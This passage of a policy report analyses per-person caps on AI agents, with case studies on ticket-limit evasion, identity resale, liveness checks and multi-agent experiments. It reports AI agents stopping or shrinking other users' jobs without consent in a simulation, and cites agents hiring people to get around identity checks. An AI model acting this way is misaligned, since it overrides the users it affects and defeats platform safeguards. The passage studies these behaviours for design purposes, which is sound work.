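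Idena did limit the operators' voting power. From March 2021, an operator could openly register accounts as a group and no longer had to run separate software for each one. In exchange, the whole group had a single vote. By May 2022, groups of more than 15 accounts held 61% of all accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. This worked because the operators wanted money more than votes. It would not work on a review site, where operators want votes and would not agree to give them up.

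People have sold World credentials too. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports of sellers on Chinese websites offering verifications from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an alleged price of $30 for a World ID. At that price, 200 identities would cost $6,000, more than 100 times as much as 200 US phone verifications. Requiring an iris scan therefore seems to make evasion much more expensive, but still affordable for someone with a valuable enough goal.

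### Ticket limits and the BOTS Act

Concert ticketing is one of the longest-running tests of per-person limits. In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their posted limits. Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (2025) described the suit, filed in August 2025, as only the second enforcement of the law.

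The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Key Investment Group, a reseller in Maryland, of buying at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster for nearly $57 million in just over a year, and reselling some of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, it allegedly bought 273 through 49 accounts. That many accounts could have bought 294 tickets without any of them exceeding the limit.

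Ticketmaster also checked payment cards and network addresses, and sometimes texted a code to the buyer's phone. According to the FTC, the company often got past all these checks, using thousands of accounts and card numbers. Each check probably raised the price of an identity, but none required each account to belong to a different person.

CBS News' *FTC can advance lawsuit against Maryland men accused of making millions* reports that the men allegedly made more than $5.5 million using more than 13,000 accounts, or roughly $420 per account. An extra $20 per account would have cost them $260,000, less than 5% of the gain.

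Key Investment Group argues that the law doesn't apply because people, not bots, bought the tickets. According to Pollstar, a concert trade magazine, the company also says Ticketmaster knew about its accounts and didn't really enforce the limits. In April 2026, a federal judge rejected the argument about bots and let the case proceed (Koenig, 2026, *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*). In June the judge dismissed the company's lawsuit against the FTC because the company can raise the same constitutional arguments in its defence (Koenig, 2026, *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*). No court has yet decided whether the company broke the law.

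Legal penalties can make evasion more expensive even where identities are cheap. A ticket broker in Georgia agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims that it hoarded tickets through intermediaries, according to Law360's *Ticket Broker Pays $300K To Settle Concert Resale Claims*. But the BOTS Act covers only event tickets, so it wouldn't apply to someone who evades a forum's cap on agents.

### Why a platform may tolerate extra accounts

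A platform can also profit from people who exceed its limits. In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, for allegedly letting brokers exceed ticket limits. According to the FTC, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, an average of about 95 tickets per event.

If the FTC's allegations are true, Ticketmaster could tell who held the accounts and which brokers were exceeding the limits through TradeDesk, a program it offered brokers that gathers tickets from many accounts into one place. The FTC quotes an executive's email saying that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". It also alleges that Ticketmaster decided against outside identity checks in 2021 because they were "too effective".

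Ticketmaster's alleged motive is fees, because it can charge once when a broker buys a ticket and again when a fan buys it from the broker. Insurance Journal's *FTC Says Live Nation, Ticketmaster Joined With Ticket Brokers to Exploit Fans* (2025) reports that Ticketmaster earned $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024, though some of that may have come from tickets bought within the limits. According to the FTC, as reported by the payments news site PYMNTS, Ticketmaster flagged Key Investment Group and other brokers as early as 2018 but warned internally that tighter enforcement could have a "serious negative economic impact".

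Ticketmaster says it enforces its limits and isn't liable for what brokers do. *Live Nation Says FTC Twists BOTS Act To Target Ticketmaster* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the companies told the court in October 2026 that the FTC was targeting them "for not perfectly blocking all ticket purchase abuse". No check stops everyone, so this is a fair point about enforcement in general, but it doesn't address the claim that Ticketmaster rejected a check because it worked.

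A judge refused to dismiss the case on 28 September. On 19 November the FTC and the states asked the court to strike 10 of the companies' 12 defences, according to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*. They argue that the BOTS Act makes Ticketmaster responsible when it takes part in reselling tickets that brokers got by evading its limits. If the court agrees, ignoring extra accounts could become expensive for ticket sellers. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation has proposed October 2028.

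Platforms for agents can have similar motives. A network that charges for each account or action earns more from someone with 1,000 agents than from someone with five, and a high membership total, such as Moltbook's, can attract attention and investors. But a platform also pays for overloaded servers, so it has good reason to enforce limits on requests. Fake reviews and hoarded tickets mainly hurt its users, and a platform may tolerate them for years.

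### X's checks on flagged accounts

A platform can suspend hundreds of millions of accounts without making new ones scarce. De Wolfe reports in *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts* that the social network X told British MPs it had suspended more than 800 million accounts in one year for manipulation. That is more than two for each of X's monthly users, who number about 300 million.

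In October 2026, X added a "liveness check" to find out whether a person runs a suspicious account (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X may ask for the check if its systems detect "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to its announcement, quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Most honest users should never see the check, so it burdens users less than verifying everyone would.

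A liveness check shows that a living person is present, but one person could pass it for 50 accounts unless X compares each result with earlier ones.

An evader can also abandon any account that X flags. Suppose an account costs $0.10, X flags one in five, and paying someone to pass the check costs $1. Buying a replacement is cheaper, and getting 100 accounts past the system takes 125 purchases, so the effective price per account rises only from $0.10 to $0.125. The check matters more for accounts that are hard to replace, such as those with many followers.

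It may also do little for platforms that use X accounts as anchors. Someone who opens an X account just to claim an agent on Moltbook needs to publish only one post, which may not look unusual enough to trigger a check.

### What a perfect cap would still miss

Even if every person had exactly one identity, a platform could count only the agents that register with it. If 20 platforms each allow five agents per person, one person can register 100 agents without exceeding any platform's cap. To enforce a combined cap, the platforms would need a shared identifier for each person, which they can't have if each site receives a different nullifier for the same person.

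Stricter rules in one place can move activity elsewhere. After Russia banned registering accounts through third parties, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, but vendors operating from Russia kept selling verifications with other countries' numbers. Similarly, creators who reach the cap on one platform could take their extra agents to another. The cap still helps protect the first platform's votes and servers, but the total number of agents may hardly change.

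Agents that people host themselves may never register anywhere. Someone with enough hardware can run 1,000 agents that exchange messages on a private network, where no platform can count them. Many tasks on public sites, such as reading pages or paying for single requests through the x402 payment protocol, also need no account. A cap on registrations has no effect on these agents, so a site has to limit or charge for their requests.

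One capable agent can also do the work of many. A registered agent can direct hundreds of unregistered copies that do research and write drafts, while only one account with a normal number of posts appears on the platform. An action cap limits the number of posts or messages but not the work behind each one. A limit of 50 messages a day might make a crude spammer harmless but do little against an agent that studies 50 people and writes each a different, convincing message. Any fixed cap therefore becomes less restrictive as agents improve.

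A cap also doesn't make different people's agents independent of one another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on the same model responded similarly to a shared warning about other drivers, which left the group worse off. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction, though less completely. If 10,000 people each have one agent on the same model, the agents may make similar purchases or cast similar votes even though nobody controls them all.

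### One agent per person or one shared agent

People who each have their own agent may get worse results than if they shared one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. In one arrangement, a single agent received everyone's requests. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other.

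The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models. For the first two settings, the scores are the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, shared agent |
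|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a budget for AI use | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Developers merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Patients booking at a full clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request. The shared agent honoured that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

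The separate agents failed in several ways. In the budget setting, many did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Agents on OpenAI's and Qwen's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. In the group orders, users' special requests nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message wasn't yet in that agent's working context when it paid.

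Better rules closed much of the gap between separate agents and a shared one. At the clinic, more specific instructions raised the separate agents' success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the shared agent's scores. For group orders, instructions helped less than enforcement. Written house rules improved the results but left them well below the shared agent's. Paliskara and colleagues then made the server block payment until the agent had read its messages, and reran the cases that had failed. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73.1% of these cases with the block and 45.5% when rerun without it.

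The experiments involved groups of 4 to 52 agents, with no user trying to cheat. They didn't test a cap on agents or compare one agent per person with several, so they provide no support for letting one person run 1,000 agents. They do suggest that a rule of one agent per person can leave a group with a poor result even if everyone obeys it.

A platform with a one-agent-per-person rule should treat one as a maximum and let people share an agent. If the platform can link an agent to only one creator, an agent that serves eight people gets one person's allowance. The platform could record all eight people and combine their allowances. If each person is allowed 50 actions a day, their shared agent could take 400.

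Votes are harder to combine. If the shared agent can cast eight votes, someone who has rented seven identities can use it to cast all eight. Idena's rule of one vote per group would prevent this, but it would also leave eight honest people with one vote instead of eight. The platform could ask each person to approve their own vote, which would let the honest group keep all eight but wouldn't stop someone from paying seven people to approve.

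## Costs to legitimate users and the exceptions that reduce them

Some legitimate work needs hundreds or thousands of agents, far more than a cap of one or five would allow. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reported that its agents had found an unusual enzyme system by searching DNA databases. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search and picked out 3,500 examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic's statement says the same analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. The agents surveyed 1.9 billion protein clusters, according to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. A biologist who recently finished a doctorate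 in Copenhagen says the finding repeats unpublished work, but that dispute is about who found the system first.

Mathematicians' projects are similar in scale. In September, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof took 11 days and used 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents repeated the job in 30 hours, and that another team of more than 1,000 spent eight days writing a prototype operating system. OpenAI put 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.

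### Where a cap would affect this work

A platform's enrolment cap would not affect most of these agents, because they run on their creator's own systems. The Russian-language article *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) reports that in the 30-hour proof, one lead agent used a shared database to direct 999 helpers, each with its own virtual machine. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes projects with tens of thousands of agents that also relied on a single organisation's computers.

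The 11-day proof is the exception. Its agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform where anyone with an agent can contribute proofs. DAPLab reports that earlier attempts without Prove2Me failed because agents lost track of their progress and duplicated work. If Prove2Me had allowed only five agents per creator, a team of dozens of agents would have had to share accounts or work elsewhere.

A cap on agents per person would have done very little to protect Prove2Me. Its server checks every proof, so even 1,000 agents can't get a false theorem accepted. They could flood the platform with false or pointless statements, but Chen and colleagues limit that damage by having humans review only each project's main goal, its definitions and the key steps towards it. The scarce resource is computer time for checking proofs, which a platform can ration directly.

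Axiom, a company that runs a proof-checking service, limits how many requests a user can have in progress at once. It released the service to the public on 5 March and said the next day that its limits had been "unintentionally too restrictive". It raised them from 4 requests to 20 for users with an API key, and from 1 to 10 for anonymous users. A platform that sets its first cap without data from real users can easily be wrong by a similar factor.

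Agents also depend on other people's services for data. Anthropic expects that designers of biological databases will have to plan for agents as "scaled users", and gives the example of NCBI Virus, which virologists use to retrieve genetic sequences. If 950 agents each requested records from such a database, they could use up one person's allowance almost immediately. A bulk download would probably serve them better than a higher cap, and it would put less load on the server.

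Businesses run into registration limits when each of their customers needs a separate agent on a public platform. The platform can solve this by counting each agent against the customer who owns it, as Telegram does, but only if every customer has an account on the platform.

Researchers who study platforms can't avoid the caps by using their own computers, because they need to test the platform itself. A perfectly enforced cap of one account per person would have prevented Gal Nagli's 500,000 test registrations on Moltbook and the Cambridge team's repeated attempts to verify Facebook accounts.

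### What identification costs everyone else

A cap per person also burdens people who want only one agent, since everyone has to pass the identity check. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how many honest people fail such a check. An automated consumer credit system required applicants to have a working mobile number and a working email address. Roughly one in nine had only one of the two, usually because they had forgotten or lost access to an old email address. These applicants couldn't finish the process, even if they were creditworthy.

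Requiring both a phone number and an email address excluded about 11% of credit applicants, even though these are among the easiest anchors to obtain. The share may be lower among people who run AI agents, but at the same rate, a platform with 900,000 honest applicants would turn away about 100,000.

Checks that rely on digital identity documents exclude other groups. Porcelli acknowledges that the Clear Human Web would shut out people who live outside the EU and anyone without a personal device that can run the wallet. It would also give governments a new power to stop someone from collecting more tokens by revoking their identity data. Tokens the person already holds would work only until the end of the epoch.

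Disabled people can fail checks for human behaviour, which look for the usual patterns of someone using a keyboard, screen and browser. Cloudflare gives the example of a visually impaired person with a screen reader, who may not fit these patterns. People who rely on an agent to operate websites would also lose more from an action cap. If a platform allowed each agent 50 actions a day, including clicks, most people could browse by hand and save all 50 for automated tasks, but someone who needs an agent for every click would get only 50 clicks a day. The platform can avoid this by not counting reading and navigation, or by letting such an agent work within its user's ordinary limits.

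Identification can also expose people who need anonymity, even if no single organisation knows everything about them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for China in which the Ministry of Public Security knows a person's identity, while a second body, SIC, knows which agents belong to the same anonymous person. Each person goes through the identity check only once, however many agents they register. But SIC can combine the records of all of a person's agents into one profile. If one agent looks for a divorce lawyer, another orders medicine and a third comments on local politics, the combination may be enough to identify their creator. The design also makes it easier to register agents under a willing stand-in's name, because the stand-in has to appear for only one check.

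Organisations that check identities are attractive targets for thieves. In US states that require age checks, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that do them, according to a study that Porcelli cites. It often asks for a face photo, a government ID and the name of the site the person wants to visit, so a breach could reveal what people read as well as who they are. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that attackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that had used them to review appeals about users' ages. Platforms can reduce this risk by storing only a nullifier, which is enough to count a person's agents.

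### Cloudflare's warning about required proofs

Anonymous credentials prevent many of these leaks, but they could also make identity checks more common. Cloudflare, which is helping to develop them, warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". Today a token may show only that someone solved a puzzle. Once browsers and websites can exchange such tokens, a site could just as easily demand proof of an Apple or Google account, or of an approved device, which would exclude people with older devices.

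Cloudflare replies that sites already restrict access and that the alternatives are worse. Many platforms require identification, and sites block traffic from shared network addresses. Without anonymous proofs, sites tell visitors to switch browsers, link an account or turn off their VPN. Some people can't comply because they don't know their connection passes through a shared address. With an explicit proof, people can see what a site requests, and their browser can help them refuse.

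This reply is fairly convincing for a site that would otherwise track its visitors. It is weaker for a platform that could do without identification, such as one that only needs to protect its servers and can limit requests directly. Cloudflare proposes stopping the checks if people can no longer reach the web with a device and browser they built themselves, but it doesn't explain who would make sites stop, and by then many sites might depend on them.

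### A flat cap and a tiered cap compared

The most common remedy for large legitimate users is a higher tier for verified organisations. Suppose an individual wants 3 agents, a small firm wants 60 (one for each customer), and a spammer wants 1,000. The spammer can pay $5 for each personal identity that passes the platform's check, or $300 to set up each company and get it verified.

| | Flat cap of 5 | Flat cap of 100 | 5 per person, 100 per verified organisation |
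|---|---|---|---|
| Individual who wants 3 | Gets 3 | Gets 3 | Gets 3 |
| Small firm that wants 60 | Gets 5 | Gets 60 | Gets 60 after a company check |
| Spammer who wants 1,000 | Pays $1,000 for 200 identities | Pays $50 for 10 identities | Pays $1,000 for 200 identities, or $3,000 for 10 companies |

Raising the cap for everyone helps the firm but makes the spammer's campaign 20 times cheaper. The tiered cap helps the firm just as much and gives the spammer nothing, because companies cost more per agent than personal identities do. This holds as long as:

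*cost of an organisation ÷ its cap ≥ cost of a personal identity ÷ its cap*

In the example, a personal identity costs the spammer $1 per agent, so a verified company with 100 agents has to cost at least $100 to give the spammer no advantage. If the platform's check is weak enough to pass a $40 shell company, the spammer can get 1,000 agents for $400. The platform could remove this advantage by lowering the organisation cap to 40, but then the firm would be 20 agents short. It could also ask for tax records or several years of accounts, which are harder to fake, but a new honest firm wouldn't have them either.

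Votes need a separate rule. If every agent can vote, the spammer gets 1,000 votes under any of these caps. If each creator has one vote, the spammer gets 200 by using personal identities and only 10 by using companies. The firm loses only votes it doesn't need, since its agents are there to serve customers.

### Small developers and competition

A tier for organisations leaves out people who do similar work without a company. A freelancer who runs 60 agents for clients would still get only five. Anthropic similarly restricts its Claude Mythos 5.2 model to organisations that it has vetted. Everyone else can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, and an earlier model answers any requests that these safeguards block, according to Mediasat. Agent platforms could likewise restrict extra agents instead of refusing them. For example, a platform could let the freelancer's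 sixth agent read and write drafts but not publish them.

Some services sell higher caps. At Google Cloud, users of the cheapest edition can't build agents in the company's agent builder and can only run ones that colleagues share with them. This is reasonable as pricing, but as a defence against abuse it favours people who can pay, including profitable spammers, and excludes many students and volunteers.

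Exceptions can also favour a platform's own products. Microsoft exempts its own platforms from the cap of 250 agent identities per blueprint. There may be a technical reason for this, but a competitor that needs 300 identities has to work around a limit that doesn't apply to Microsoft's software.

Small developers also have little to offer in a negotiation. A platform may agree to a special limit for a customer that brings in millions of dollars but leave a single developer's request in a queue. Axiom has a public link for requesting more capacity, so everyone can at least ask in the same place. A platform could go further by publishing what applicants have to show and how soon it will answer. Spammers would see this too, so the criteria should require evidence that is hard to fake.

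### What other exceptions give back to abusers

A platform can raise limits for creators who behave well, which helps people without a company or much money. Cosmic's *Agent signup* describes a website-content service that lifts a new agent's restrictions once the agent returns a code emailed to a human. Returning the code proves access to an inbox but not good conduct.

Suppose each creator starts with five agents and the cap doubles after every 90 days without an offence, up to 80. The small firm has to wait 360 days before it can run all 60. A spammer who waits as long can run 1,000 agents with only 13 identities, and pays $65 instead of $1,000. Creators can also sell accounts with a good record. Letting good conduct raise the number of messages or requests is therefore safer than letting it raise the number of votes, because a platform can notice abuse of messages or requests and lower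 the limit again. A slow increase also protects established firms from competition, because a new competitor starts with a sixteenth of their allowance.

Refundable deposits would let the firm start at once. If the first five agents are free and each additional one needs a $20 deposit, the firm must set aside $1,100, at a cost of about $55 a year at 5% interest. The spammer must deposit $19,900 for 995 additional agents, but if the platform catches none of them, a month's interest is only about $83, far less than the $1,000 for 200 identities. The platform would have to catch at least 46 of the 995 agents and keep their deposits for the spammer to spend as much as the identities cost. Deposits are therefore a good exception on platforms that detect most abuse, but a poor one for fake reviews, which can go unnoticed for months.

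Approved research access could let a university register, say, 200 test agents for three months. The platform can leave their votes out of public totals, which removes most of the benefit of pretending to be a researcher. Platforms may also reject the researchers most likely to embarrass them, which is a harder problem to solve. Moltbook, for example, might not have approved the 500,000 test registrations that showed it had no limit. The EU's Digital Services Act partly avoids this problem by having national regulators, instead of the platforms, approve researchers who want data from very large platforms. But the Act doesn't give those researchers a right to run test accounts.

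Appeals are the main protection for people whom a check wrongly rejects. The Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to let users contest a suspension free of charge, and not to leave the decision entirely to software. It is less clear that this covers people who fail the check at registration. Abusers gain little from appealing if their agents stay suspended during the review, but they can waste the reviewers' time. Reviewing appeals for 200 suspended identities at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, and a language model can write the appeals almost for free. Slow decisions also hurt honest creators, because the firm can't serve its 60 customers while it waits.

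People without the usual documents or phone number need another way to register, such as a video call. If each call takes 15 minutes, calls with the 100,000 people in the earlier example would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 12 or 13 people. The operators of the credit system in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* considered a route for applicants with one contact channel but abandoned the idea. An alternative route can also become the easiest one to abuse, since anyone can claim to have no phone. Porcelli cites a study of an online marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include getting around identity checks, at a median price of $25. The platform therefore has to make passing the alternative check twice about as hard as passing the standard check twice.

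Platforms can spare the most people by requiring identification only for influential actions and claims on scarce goods. A platform could let anyone register agents that read, search and write private drafts, limiting only the load they cause. It would ask for proof that a distinct person is behind an agent when the agent first votes, reviews a product or claims a limited good. The 950 agents searching for enzymes would need no check, and neither would most people whose agents never vote.

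If a platform requires verification only for influential actions, abusers can still run many unverified agents, so the platform has to choose those actions carefully. A thousand agents that can't vote could still post the same opinion and make it look popular, which is a reason to require verification for public posts too. People who can't pass the check would still be unable to vote. If the platform accepts several kinds of anchor to include more of them, anyone who holds two may be able to vote twice.
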